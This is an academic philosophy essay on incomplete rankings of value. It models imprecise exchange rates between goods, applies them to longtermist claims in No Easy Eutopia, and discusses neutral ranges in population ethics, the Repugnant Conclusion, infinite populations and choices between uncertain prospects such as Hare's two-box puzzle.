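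Suppose the Varied future contains 10 units of friendship and the Blissful future 20 units of pleasure, ignoring whatever else they contain. The table gives the worth, in units of pleasure, of these two futures, an improved Blissful future, and a tiny future with a little of both goods.

| Future | Friendship | Pleasure | Worth at rate 1 | Worth at rate 2 | Worth at rate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
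| Varied | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Blissful | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Improved Blissful | 0 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Tiny | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The Blissful future is better at rate 1 and the Varied future is better at rate 4, so the two are unranked. We only need to check the lowest and highest rates, because each total changes linearly with the rate, so a future that is ahead at both ends is ahead in between. Raising the Blissful future's pleasure to 39 units leaves the two unranked, because the Varied future is still ahead by one unit at rate 4. At 40 units, double the original amount, the two tie at rate 4 and the Blissful future is ahead at every lower rate, so it is better.

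If both futures are multiplied by a billion, the Blissful future has 20 billion units of pleasure and can gain another 19 billion without becoming better than the Varied future. That gain is nearly a billion times the pleasure in the original Blissful future. But doubling its pleasure is still enough to make the Blissful future better, because the ratio between the amounts hasn't changed.

At every rate, each of the original futures is worth at least 40 times as much as the tiny future.

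The width of the range of admissible rates determines how large an improvement it can take to rank two futures. Moving from a lower rate to a higher one multiplies a future's total by between one and four, so the ratio between two futures' totals can change by a factor of at most four. If one future is ahead of another at just one admissible rate, making it four times as good puts it ahead at all of them. With more than two goods, the limit is the widest range between any two of them.

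We have to compare two futures one rate at a time. If we instead gave each future a range of totals and called two futures unranked when their ranges overlapped, we would fail to rank some clear improvements. The Varied future would range from 10 to 40, and perhaps from 10.1 to 40.4 with a better orchestra. These ranges overlap, yet the orchestra makes the future better at every rate. This problem also led Rabinowicz to prefer orderings to intervals.

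Raz, Chang and Broome could all accept the arithmetic, though Broome would treat each rate as one admissible meaning of "better". An epistemicist would say that only one rate is correct, but even then a planner who unknowingly chose the worse future in this example would lose at most half of the value she could have had.

The model also makes the range look too precise. The admissible rates are unlikely to stop at exactly 4, so an improvement to 39 or 41 units might be a borderline case. The range still has a limit, though a vague one, if some larger improvement clearly exceeds it.

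### Views that admit no rate

The result depends on having a lowest and a highest rate. Lederman also considers Converse Pareto, the principle that one outcome is at least as good as another only if it contains at least as much of every good. The model reduces to this principle when the lowest rate falls to zero and the highest rises without limit. Any trade-off, however lopsided, then leaves the options unranked.

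On this principle, no increase in pleasure could make the Blissful future better than the Varied one. Even the tiny future could not be ranked against either, since it has a little pleasure, which the Varied future lacks, and a little friendship, which the Blissful future lacks. Lederman uses the principle only to simplify a proof and calls it implausible for many applications. He adds that defenders of incomplete preferences generally expect a large enough improvement to settle most comparisons.

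Chang gives a reason to agree with them in her introduction to the 1997 collection. She calls an exceptionally fine example of a value *notable* and an exceptionally poor one *nominal*. A notable example of one kind of achievement is better than a nominal example of another, as Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi. Chang uses such pairs to argue that goods are not incomparable simply because they are of different kinds. Talentlessi's work has the same kinds of merit as Michelangelo's, but to a far smaller degree. So if a difference in kind made Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable, it would also make Mozart and Talentlessi incomparable, and they are not.

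She makes a similar point about commuting. Driving is more relaxing than taking the train in that it is more reliable, but less relaxing in that the driver has to deal with traffic. Suppose the tracks are so rickety that nobody can tell when a train will arrive. The train is still better in one respect, because it spares the passenger the traffic, but it is clearly less relaxing overall.

These examples make a convincing case against Converse Pareto, but they do not refute a bounded range of rates. Chang says that her opponents must either treat comparisons between notable and nominal goods as exceptions, which she expects to be ad hoc, or base incomparability on something finer than a difference in kind. The range of rates is a finer basis. Ten units of friendship are better than one unit of pleasure at every admissible rate but are unranked against 20 units of pleasure, even though the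 difference in kind is the same in both cases. Someone who shares Raz's view can therefore accept that Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi and still hold that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

Someone might also think that a unit of friendship is worth at least 1 unit of pleasure, with no upper limit to the range. No amount of pleasure would then make the Blissful future better than the Varied one, but 10 units of friendship would not be better than 20 units of pleasure either. Anyone who holds this view has to accept that a single friendship is not worse than a galaxy full of bliss.

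### Where the fixed factor fails

The argument for a fixed factor assumed that futures contain only good things. If a future also contains suffering, giving suffering more weight lowers the future's total value and may turn it from positive to negative. In his introduction to the Forethought series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, William MacAskill estimates that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering deserve around 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. Suppose that every weight in that range were admissible, and that a future contained 7 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Each unit of suffering, together with its 7 units of happiness, would then be worth 3 at a weight of 4 and −3 at a weight of 10.

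This future cannot be ranked against a barren one, and making it a billion times larger would not change that, because the happiness and the suffering would grow together. Only a change in their proportions would make a ranking possible. With 10 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, the future would be at least as good as a barren one at every weight. So a planner may be able to rank two good futures that differ greatly in size and still be unable to tell whether a very large mixed future is better than a barren one.

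A limit on how much value one of the goods can add causes a different problem. Suppose that extra pleasure adds less and less, so that its total contribution approaches 30 units but never reaches 30. The Varied future is worth 40 units at the highest rate, so no amount of extra pleasure could make the Blissful future better. Making the Blissful future four times as valuable would still be enough, but pleasure alone could not do that.

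### Measuring value without a complete ranking

The model assumes that friendship and pleasure come in units. A unit of friendship has to measure how much value the friendship contributes. It cannot be an hour spent with friends, because more of a good is not always better and, as Chang remarks, a person can be too friendly.

Measurement theory addresses whether numbers of this kind make sense when some pairs are unranked. We measure length by laying copies of a standard rod end to end and counting them, which theorists call *extensive* measurement. The standard theories require that every two objects be comparable and that none be infinitely greater than another. Carlson (2011), in *Non-Archimedean extensive measurement with incomparability*, develops a theory without either requirement and proves a result analogous to the standard theorem. The theory therefore allows for gaps in the ranking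 and for views on which some goods are infinitely better than others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems to disagree, since its entry holds that two things with no positive relation between them cannot be on the same cardinal scale. The model shows how both claims could be true. If a future's value grows in proportion to its contents, two copies of the Varied future are exactly twice as good as one, because they are twice as good at every rate. But there is no single number for how many times better the Varied future is than the Blissful one. A planner can therefore say exactly how many times better some futures are than others, even though some pairs are unranked.

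### Scores that become intervals

Moorhouse and MacAskill need such comparisons because *No Easy Eutopia* is about how much of the available value most futures would achieve. Their scale puts extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A "mostly-great" future scores above 0.5 and a "eutopia" above 0.9. They define a best feasible future as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. They argue that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, and that a civilisation is unlikely to reach one without aiming for it.

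In the note where they call completeness a very substantive assumption, they also call for further work on how plausible it is that betterness is highly incomplete and how such incompleteness would affect their perspective. The exchange-rate model gives a partial answer.

A percentile requires an order, and the first change is that this order now depends on the rate. Suppose a civilisation can divide its resources between friendship and pleasure in any proportion. It would produce the Varied future if it spent everything on friendship and the Blissful future if it spent everything on pleasure. At rate 1 the Blissful future is the best available, so it scores 1 and the Varied future scores 0.5. At rate 4 the scores are reversed. Each future therefore has a range of scores from 0.5 to 1.

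If a civilisation divided its resources equally, it would have 5 units of friendship and 10 of pleasure. That future would score 0.75 at rate 1, 1 at rate 2 and 0.75 at rate 4, and every other division scores below 0.75 at one of these rates. So if a eutopia must score above 0.9 at every admissible rate, no future open to this civilisation is one. If it only has to score above 0.9 at some admissible rate, every future open to the civilisation is a eutopia, because every division scores 1 at rate 2. Claims about whether a future passes a threshold as fine as 0.9 are therefore unreliable if the ranking is incomplete.

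Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim about scale holds up much better. They count 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would score one 20-billionth. If each galaxy could hold either a Varied or a Blissful future, a Blissful Milky Way would score between one 40-billionth and one 20-billionth, depending on the rate. The difference is negligible for their purposes. But the claim assumes that a larger future is better because it contains more good lives, which anyone who accepts a neutral range for added lives would dispute.

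They also argue that, if value grows in proportion to resources, there must be a single most "value-efficient" arrangement of matter, and that the best outcome contains as many copies of it as possible. They think an exact tie between two arrangements is possible but unlikely. This conclusion fails because the Blissful arrangement is the most efficient at rates below 2 and the Varied one is the most efficient at rates above 2, so no arrangement is the most efficient at every rate.

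However, the targets may all be narrow. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value per unit of resources is probably *fat-tailed*, meaning that a few uses of resources are far better than nearly all the others. Part of their evidence is a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A future's score can change by a factor of at most four across the admissible rates, so a future that scores 0.001 at one rate scores at most 0.004 at any other. If most futures fall far short of the best at one admissible rate, they therefore fall far short at all of them, and the central claim of *No Easy Eutopia* still holds.

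MacAskill's comparison of priorities becomes less exact. He supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that, if it survives, its future will be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk to survival would then add 2 per cent of the best feasible value, and making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. If the 10 per cent becomes a range from 5 to 20 per cent, the advantage falls from 76 times at the low end to 16 times at the high end. The advantage would be somewhat smaller than this because no single future is best at every rate, but improving the surviving futures remains the larger problem on his assumptions.

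The essay also suggests that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In a toy model with five factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, the expected value is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. Factors that multiply have no fixed exchange rate, because extra happiness adds more value to a future that already has autonomy. Incompleteness in the ranking could instead come from the weight given to each factor.

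Suppose that on one admissible weighting a future's value is friendship to the power 2/3 multiplied by pleasure to the power 1/3, and that on another the powers are swapped. Compare a future with 1,000 units of friendship and 1 of pleasure to one with 1 of friendship and 1,000 of pleasure. The first future is worth 100 on the first weighting and 10 on the second, and these values are reversed for the other future. One of them has to become ten times as good before the comparison is settled. If we replace 1,000 with a million, it has to become a hundred times as good. The factor is no longer fixed but grows as the futures become more lopsided.

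The multiplicative model still supports the warning that one flaw can ruin a future. If one of two factors falls to a thousandth of its maximum and the other stays at its maximum, the future keeps a tenth of its value under the gentler weighting and a hundredth under the harsher one, so it is not mostly great under either.

All these results assume an illustrative range of 1 to 4. Nobody has measured the real range, and it may be much wider when the goods are extreme. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky's remark that a person could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic seizures. Taken literally, with a few seconds counted as three, that is a rate of about a hundred million to one. They suspect that he was exaggerating. But suppose someone accepted every rate from one to a hundred million between ecstasy and ordinary happiness. If she could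 not rank one galaxy of ecstasy against one of ordinary happiness, 20 billion galaxies of ordinary happiness would still be at least 200 times as good for her as one galaxy of ecstasy. She could rank very few futures of similar size against each other, but she would still favour using most of the available galaxies over using one.

### Parity and very large stakes

*Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* (Yeoh, 2025), an essay on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, uses parity to question a common argument for giving priority to the far future. Proponents of the argument multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability. They conclude that even a small chance of securing the future outweighs large and certain benefits now, because the future could contain so many people.

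Yeoh compares ending global poverty, which would certainly help hundreds of millions of people within a generation, with a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing an extinction that would eliminate trillions of future lives. He suggests that the two are on a par, because the first serves justice and dignity while the second serves survival, and these values cannot be measured on a single scale. If so, it would be rational to choose either.

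He is right for some numbers. Suppose one programme lifts 500 million people out of poverty and the other has a 0.1 per cent chance of one trillion future lives, or one billion lives on average. If a future life is worth between 0.25 and 4 times as much as one person's escape from poverty, the billion lives are worth between 250 million and 4 billion escapes. That range includes 500 million, so the two programmes are unranked.

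But Yeoh also wants parity to show that a very large payoff does not automatically outweigh present goods, and a bounded range of rates does not support this. If the future contained a thousand times as many lives, the second programme would be worth at least 250 billion escapes from poverty, 500 times as much as the first. Longtermists often consider futures at least that large, such as a civilisation spread across 20 billion galaxies. To resist them by appealing to parity, Yeoh would need a range of rates wide enough to cover the difference.

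He could instead accept no rate at all, but that would be a poor defence of present people. Ending global poverty could not then be ranked against a one-in-a-billion chance of adding a single happy life to the far future, since the two serve different goods. This would also depart from Chang's idea of parity, which he borrows. She thinks that things on a par are in the same neighbourhood overall, and she compares Mozart with Talentlessi to argue that a difference in kind is not enough to put them there.

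Yeoh's other example compares a programme that certainly saves 10 million lives with one that has a 0.0001 per cent chance of saving trillions. Both benefits consist of lives, so a range of exchange rates between goods is irrelevant. The expected number of lives saved also favours the gamble less than Yeoh assumes. A 0.0001 per cent chance of saving one trillion lives saves one million on average, so the gamble saves more lives on average only if more than 10 trillion are at stake. Someone might still refuse it with 100 trillion at stake because she distrusts tiny probabilities, but that is an objection to how the argument treats risk.

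Yeoh also thinks that duties to people alive now should limit what we do for the sake of the far future. That view does not require parity, since Moorhouse and MacAskill assume a complete ranking and still accept that it may be wrong to choose the better of two outcomes, for instance when this would impose large risks on other people.

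## Futures with different numbers of people

The Varied and Blissful futures contain the same number of lives, but most choices that shape the long run also change how many people will ever live. Someone who survives a road accident may have children, and then descendants for centuries. Climate change will kill some people and force others to migrate, which will alter the size of later generations. Extinction would prevent every later life. Comparing futures of different sizes gives a second reason to think that some pairs are unranked, and that reason would hold even if a unit of friendship were worth exactly two units of pleasure.

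### Neutral about making happy people

Most people think it is good to improve the lives of those who exist, but not good in itself to create more people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality and finds it in everyday practice. Economists who put a value on safer roads count the lives saved but almost never the survivors' descendants, who will usually have far more welfare in total than the survivors. A shortage of resources doesn't explain this omission, because existing people use resources too and we spend a great deal on keeping them alive.

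The intuition does not apply to every life. Hardly anyone is neutral about creating a person who will only suffer, and some people think it good to create a person whose life will be superb. The *neutral range* is the band of welfare levels between these extremes at which adding a person makes a future neither better nor worse.

Suppose that adding a person to a future makes it neither better nor worse at any welfare level within some range. The futures with and without her can be equally good at one of those levels at most, and must be unranked at the rest. If adding her at welfare 5 and adding her at welfare 6 were each exactly as good as not adding her, then by transitivity the two futures that contain her would be equally good. But the second is better, because it contains the same people and the only difference is that she is better off.

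### A rule with many critical levels

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson published a rule in 1996 that gives this result. Let w stand for how good a person's whole life is for her, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad. Choose a *critical level* c, subtract it from each person's welfare and add up the results:

value of a future at c = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

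One future is at least as good as another if its value is at least as great for every critical level c in the neutral range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10. Adding a person at welfare 5 then raises a future's value by 5 if c is 0 and lowers it by 5 if c is 10, so the futures with and without her are unranked. Adding a person at welfare 6 also gives a future unranked with the original, but for every c in the range it is better than adding someone at 5.

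A single critical level c would give a complete ranking, but every choice of c has an unwelcome result. If c is 0, the value of a future is its total welfare, so ten billion people at welfare 100 would be worse than two trillion people at welfare 1. Parfit used the name *Repugnant Conclusion* for the general claim that, for any number of people with excellent lives, there is a larger number of people with lives barely worth living whose existence would be better.

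If c is 10 instead, adding 21 people at welfare 5 lowers the value of a future by 105, while adding one person at −90 lowers it by only 100. Creating one tormented person would then be better than creating 21 people whose lives are good for them. Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* shows that any single level above zero has this kind of consequence, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the *Sadistic Conclusion*. If c instead covers the whole range from 0 to 10, both pairs are unranked.

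As with exchange rates, the arithmetic is the same whether the range reflects parity, as Rabinowicz thinks, or indeterminacy, as Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004).

### Greedy neutrality

Suppose 100 people each lose 1 unit of welfare. This makes the future worse at every critical level c, because c makes no difference when nobody is added. Now suppose the same change also adds 21 people at welfare 5.

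| Change | Effect at c = 0 | Effect at c = 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people each lose 1 | −100 | −100 | Worse |
| 100 people each lose 1, and 21 people at welfare 5 come into existence | +5 | −205 | Unranked |
| 100 people each gain 1 | +100 | +100 | Better |
| 100 people each gain 1, and 21 people at welfare 5 come into existence | +205 | −5 | Unranked |

Adding the 21 people was supposed to be neutral, but it turns a change for the worse into an unranked one, and it does the same to a change for the better. Adding only 20 would cancel the loss at c = 0 but not at any higher level, so the future would still be worse.

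Broome calls this *greedy neutrality*, and his case for it does not depend on adding up welfare. The philosopher Katie Steele (2022) gives a small example in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, a talk at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Two people have welfare 3 and 4. Adding a third person at 1 is neutral, so the result is not worse. Changing the three levels to 3, 3 and 3 is then an improvement, because welfare is both higher in total and more equal. The improved future therefore can't be worse than the original, even though the only change for the original pair is that one of them has fallen from 4 to 3.

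Broome objects that a bad thing plus a neutral thing ought to make a bad thing. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit denies the general principle behind this objection. Like Chang, he thinks that one thing can be better than another in one way, and not worse in any other, without being better overall. Rabinowicz argues in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) that the intuition, correctly interpreted, survives Broome's criticisms.

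Parfit's point is sound, because an unranked change is not the same as no change. A student who gives up law for music has changed their life enormously, even if neither career is better. But the intuition appealed to people partly because it seemed to let them ignore population, and nobody can safely ignore a change that may cancel the badness of something else.

In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome cites an estimate that, on a pessimistic scenario, climate change will cause around 7 million deaths a year by 2100. It will also change the number of people who ever live, probably by a lot, because each generation passes the change on to the next. If the added or missing lives fall within a neutral range, the worlds with and without climate change may be unranked. Broome finds this absurd and concludes that there is no neutral range. Treating the critical level as vague helps little,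 because if there is one such level but no definite answer to where it lies, there may be no definite answer to whether climate change is bad.

Broome suggests that part of the intuition may be correct as a claim about duty. A couple may do nothing wrong by remaining childless even if the world would be better with their child in it. They would then be free not to have a child, and the two worlds could still be ranked.

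### When a future adds trillions of lives

Suppose a future adds a trillion people at welfare 5. Their contribution ranges from plus 5 trillion to minus 5 trillion as the critical level goes from 0 to 10. Even if each of the 8 billion people now alive also gained or lost 600 units, this future would still be unranked against one in which nobody is added and the welfare of existing people stays the same. A change of 600 units is much greater than the difference between an excellent life and a dreadful one, if an excellent life has welfare 100.

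Survival and extinction can be ranked again when future lives are well above the range. A trillion people at welfare 30 contribute at least 20 trillion at any critical level in the range, so a future that contains them is better than extinction. It would still be better if everyone now alive lost 200 units to bring it about. Even if only a fifth of the future people were at 30 and the rest at 5, survival would be exactly as good as extinction at c = 10 and better at every lower level, so it would be better overall.

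Two large futures can be unranked even when the lives in them are good. A life at 30 counts for 30 at the lowest neutral level and 20 at the highest, while a life at 11 counts for 11 and 1, so one life at 30 is worth between 2.7 and 20 lives at 11. The gap between these two figures widens without limit as the poorer lives approach the top of the neutral range, unlike the fixed factor between friendship and pleasure. A trillion people at 30 are better than two trillion at 11, worse than 21 trillion and unranked with ten trillion.

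These verdicts about survival require the range to have an upper limit. In versions of neutrality without one, adding a life never makes the world better, however wonderful that life is. The number of future people then gives no reason to prefer survival to extinction. Broome points out that many people who are attracted to neutrality also think extinction would be very bad, so their intuitions conflict. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick considers another reason to prevent extinction, that humanity has a value of its own regardless of how many happy lives it contains. A defender of an unlimited range could appeal to that reason.

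### Whether neutrality makes the future less demanding

In 2022 Kieran Setiya used neutrality against longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future should be a priority now. He argued that if extra lives do not make the world better in themselves, small risks of extinction no longer outweigh everything else. Steele disagrees, arguing in "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives" (in *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) that neutrality does not free us from demanding conclusions about the future.

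Steele explains the reasoning in her talk. On the total view, enough extra lives can outweigh any loss to people who already exist. If we accept neutrality and compare futures of the same size by their totals, enough extra lives in the neutral range can still *offset* any such loss, meaning that the result is not worse, even if those lives have very low positive welfare. Neutrality also allows extra lives to offset any gain to existing people, which she finds more disturbing.

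Setiya's own example illustrates the second problem. He ranks world peace above the death of 99 per cent of the world's population, which he ranks above human extinction. He thinks longtermists are wrong to make the second gap larger than the first. But if added lives are neutral however good they are, world peace is plausibly unranked with extinction, even though peace is a huge gain for everyone alive today and the people born later would have excellent lives.

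"Offset" is much weaker than "outweigh", though. An optimizer that accepts the total view has to sacrifice present people whenever enough future lives are at stake. One that accepts a neutral range need not, because refusing would not be worse, but making the sacrifice would not be worse either. Steele concludes that people who want to resist longtermist demands should question the factual assumptions, such as that our ordinary choices involve trade-offs of this kind.

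### Thornley's objections and his alternative

Thornley sharpens the complaint about greed. Suppose a life consists of dreamless sleep and a little happiness, contains nothing bad, and has welfare 1. Now compare 100 people at welfare 50 with 100 people at −50. If we add 1,112 of the sleepers to the first group, its value at c = 10 is −6,008, while the second group's is −6,000. So a future of flourishing people and contented sleepers is not better than a future of pure misery. Moving the range does not help, because Thornley shows that any range will include some lives with only good things in them or some with only bad things in them, and lives of the second kind can neutralise badness just as oddly.

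His other main objection is that a neutral range leaves no unranked pairs among futures of the same size. If two futures each contain n people, the rule subtracts n × c from both, so c cancels out and only total welfare matters. Yet a turbulent life of great joys and sorrows and a drab life of Muzak and potatoes may be unranked, and may remain so if ketchup is added to the potatoes. A neutral range therefore can't explain why the Varied and Blissful futures seem unranked.

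Thornley proposes a range of weights instead of a range of critical levels, much like the exchange rates between friendship and pleasure. In the simplest version, only happiness and suffering matter. Happiness gets a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and suffering gets the remainder. A life with 4 units of happiness and 3 of suffering is worth −0.2 at the lowest weight on happiness and 1.2 at the highest, so a future with that life added can't be ranked against the original. A completely blank life is worth 0 at every weight, so adding it is exactly neutral, and a life with some happiness and no suffering is always good to add. A life must therefore contain something bad to neutralise goodness, and something good to neutralise badness.

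Futures with the same number of people can also be unranked on this view. A life with 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is better than one with 10 and 6 at the lowest weight but worse at the highest.

The view still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, since enough lives of dreamless sleep with a gumdrop's worth of pleasure are better than any given population of wonderful lives. Thornley thinks this is easier to accept once we stop imagining how bored a human being would be in such a life. Greed also remains a problem for eventful lives. A trillion people with 9 units of happiness and 9 of suffering each contribute between −1.8 trillion and 1.8 trillion in total, which can neutralise large gains or losses elsewhere. Any recognisably human life contains some happiness and some suffering, so this is a serious limit. But a future with more than one and a half times as much happiness as suffering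 is better than extinction at every weight the view allows, which is a more natural dividing line than a critical level.

### From excellent lives to barely good ones

Parfit also derived the Repugnant Conclusion without any formula. World A contains many people with excellent lives. World B contains far more people, each slightly worse off, and it seems better than A because a large enough gain in numbers should make up for a slight loss in quality of life. World C is related to B in the same way, and the series continues down to World Z, where a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. If each world is better than the one before, Z is better than A.

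Parfit eventually answered his own argument by denying that each world is better than the one before. He thinks that things which differ greatly in quality can be "imprecisely equally good", his term for pairs that remain unranked when one of them is slightly improved. Worlds A and B might be such a pair, because A has the higher quality of life and B has more people. Since imprecise equality, like parity, is not transitive, A can still be better than Z. Parfit also suggests that a large population with a high quality of life is better than any number of lives of much lower quality, even though the value each of those lives adds does not diminish. These claims would contradict each other if goodness could be measured on a single line of numbers, so he denies that it can.

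In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang also denies that every step is an improvement, but she thinks the worlds in some zone of the series are on a par with their predecessors. We may not know where the zone begins or ends. She argues that none of incomparability, indeterminacy and Parfit's imprecision can answer every argument of this form, including one in which a year of torture seems preferable to a lifetime of minor pains.

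The chain breaks if there is just one step at which the next world is not better, so a follower of Raz could say that the two worlds at that step are incomparable. Parity seems more natural between neighbours as similar as A and B. But both explanations have to deny the seemingly obvious claim that a vast gain in numbers is worth a barely noticeable loss for each person.

Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, gives strong reasons to doubt Parfit's solution, which relies on the loss of "the best things in life" down the series. A life can contain the best things and still be barely worth living, as when sixty splendid years end in twenty years of horrible suffering. A series that ends in lives like these need not lose any of the best things, so there may be no conflict between quality and quantity to make comparisons between its worlds imprecise. If each world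 in that series is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. A drab World Z in which everyone is slightly better off than in that last world would be better still, so it too would be better than the first.

Arrhenius also considers a different route to Z. It starts with A, makes everyone slightly better off and adds people whose lives are a little less good, then brings everyone to the same level, just below that of the best-off. In Parfit's figures, the best-off fall from 101 to 99 and the others rise from 95 to 99. Repeating the two moves leads to Z. Parfit has to say that the levelling is not an improvement, and he admits that this is implausible in itself. Arrhenius observes that the worse-off may gain more of the best things in life than the better-off lose.

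A neutral range blocks this route at a different point. Both moves are improvements while the added lives have welfare above 10, but adding enough lives within the range no longer makes the world better. The rule still implies that a trillion people at welfare 11 are better than ten billion at 100. Parfit grants that this would be much less repugnant if, as Broome supposes, a life at the critical level is already reasonably good.

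### Infinitely many people

All these rules add up welfare, which is a problem if there are infinitely many people. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that an influential theory in cosmology implies that the universe contains infinitely many near-copies of everything in it. If total welfare is infinite, saving a life does not increase it. Even doubling everyone's welfare from 1 to 2 would leave the total the same.

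Tarsney and Wilkinson compare such worlds one person at a time and add up the differences. Suppose three people have welfare 0, 1 and 1 in one world and 1, 0 and 0 in another, while everyone else has the same welfare in both. The differences are −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1, so the first world is better. This principle holds in nearly every theory of infinite worlds, and someone who believes in a neutral range could apply it once for each critical level.

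The principle does not rank every pair of futures. Suppose welfare in successive generations is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for ever in one future, and 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on in another. The differences are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. They sum to 0 if we add them in pairs, but to 1 if we set the first aside and pair up the rest. Because the total depends on how we add, the principle does not rank these two futures. Such pairs are not rare. If a coin toss decided how each generation fared in each of two futures, each future's running total would almost certainly exceed the other's infinitely often.

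We could try to fill the gaps while keeping two modest conditions. First, exchanging the welfare levels of finitely many generations leaves a future equally good. Second, a future is better if some generations are better off and none is worse off. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings meeting both conditions exist. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which allows mathematicians to show that something exists without giving a rule for constructing it. But Luc Lauwers proved in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (2010) that any ranking meeting both conditions is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly.

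William Zame had reached a similar conclusion in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007). He also showed that, in simple cases, a complete ranking of this kind would count almost all pairs of futures as equally good.

Giving up impartiality between generations would avoid the problem. If each generation counts for slightly less than the one before and welfare has an upper limit, the sums are finite and the ranking is complete. Broome considers this kind of discounting as a way to limit the importance of population, but rejects it because it would make the thousands of killings in Caesar's Gallic Wars far worse than the millions in the Second World War, just for happening earlier.

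Tarsney and Wilkinson think that, to a good approximation, we can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe. A planner can then compare futures by adding up the differences within that part, so her ranking is as complete as her ranking of finite futures. They also describe improbable physical scenarios in which our actions have infinite predictable effects. In those scenarios, an impartial planner with a ranking she can write down will leave some pairs of futures unranked, even if welfare is the only good and every life has an exact value.

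## Choosing between uncertain futures

Long-term planners can't choose a future with certainty, only a policy that might lead to the Varied future, the Blissful future or something nobody foresaw. A *prospect*, or lottery, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Anyone who believes that some futures are unranked has to explain how to compare prospects whose outcomes are unranked. The difficulty of doing so has led to the sharpest formal argument that all outcomes can be ranked against each other.

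### A dollar in one of two boxes

Hare posed the best-known puzzle in *Take the sugar* (2010), and Doody retells it with two holidays in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019). Suppose a skiing holiday (A) and a beach holiday (B) are unranked for you, and stay unranked if either comes with an extra dollar. Someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight to decide which holiday's voucher goes in a larger box and which goes in a regular one. Both boxes are closed. She then adds a dollar to the larger box, and you may take either box.

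| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing and a dollar (A+) | Beach and a dollar (B+) |
| Regular box | Beach (B) | Skiing (A) |

One argument for taking the larger box is based only on your chances. Each box gives you an even chance of skiing and of the beach, but the larger box also gives you a dollar. Hare supports this argument by imagining the regular box with a dollar added. That box would be better than the plain regular box however the coin landed, and it would offer an even chance of A+ and of B+, just as the larger box does. So if you don't care which side of the coin goes with which holiday, the larger box must also be better than the regular one.

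The opposing argument is based on what you would prefer given each result of the toss. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between skiing with a dollar and the beach, and you prefer neither. If it landed tails, it is between the beach with a dollar and skiing, and again you prefer neither. So you know that you wouldn't prefer the larger box if you could see inside both, and it seems permissible to take the regular one.

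The principle behind the first argument is *stochastic dominance*. One prospect is better than another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to give you something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. The larger box has a one-in-two chance of giving you something at least as good as skiing and a dollar, and the regular box has no chance. The regular box doesn't have the higher chance for any other outcome.

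Hare cautiously favours a more general theory, Prospectism, which gives the same answer. On this theory, you should prefer one option to another if it has the higher expected value on every complete ranking that fits the preferences you do have. The larger box meets this condition because each holiday is worth more with a dollar than without.

### Chances or results

Miriam Schoenfield argues that you may take the regular box. She objects that a rule requiring the larger box demands a choice that you know will bring no improvement in value, although value is what you care about. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield argue by analogy that, since you may choose an option that is at least as good as the alternatives however things turn out, you may also choose one that is never worse.

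Doody finds neither argument convincing. When two options are equally good however things turn out, there is no reason to favour either, but when they are unranked however things turn out, their chances may still differ in a way that matters. In reply to Schoenfield, he suggests that rationality may consist in doing what you have most reason to do. The dollar is a reason to take the larger box, and anything that can be said for the regular box, about skiing or the beach, is also true of the larger one.

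But Doody thinks Prospectism goes wrong in another case. Suppose you can either pay 10 cents for the larger box or roll a die, which gives you the larger box for free on five of its faces and the regular box on the sixth. Paying leaves you with a holiday and 90 cents for sure, while rolling gives you a holiday and about 83 cents on average, so Prospectism requires you to pay. On five faces, rolling would give you the same holiday as paying and 10 cents more. On the sixth, it would give you the other holiday, which is unranked against what you would get by paying. Rolling never turns out worse and probably turns out better, and Doody finds it implausible that rolling is irrational.

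He isn't optimistic about the alternatives. One of them requires you to take the larger box in Hare's case but permits the roll. Suppose the larger box now contains several extra dollars, and you can add to the regular box either one dollar or a ticket with a tiny chance of winning a million. You would rather have the dollar. Yet on this view the regular box is worse than the larger one if you add the dollar but not if you add the ticket, because the ticket might win.

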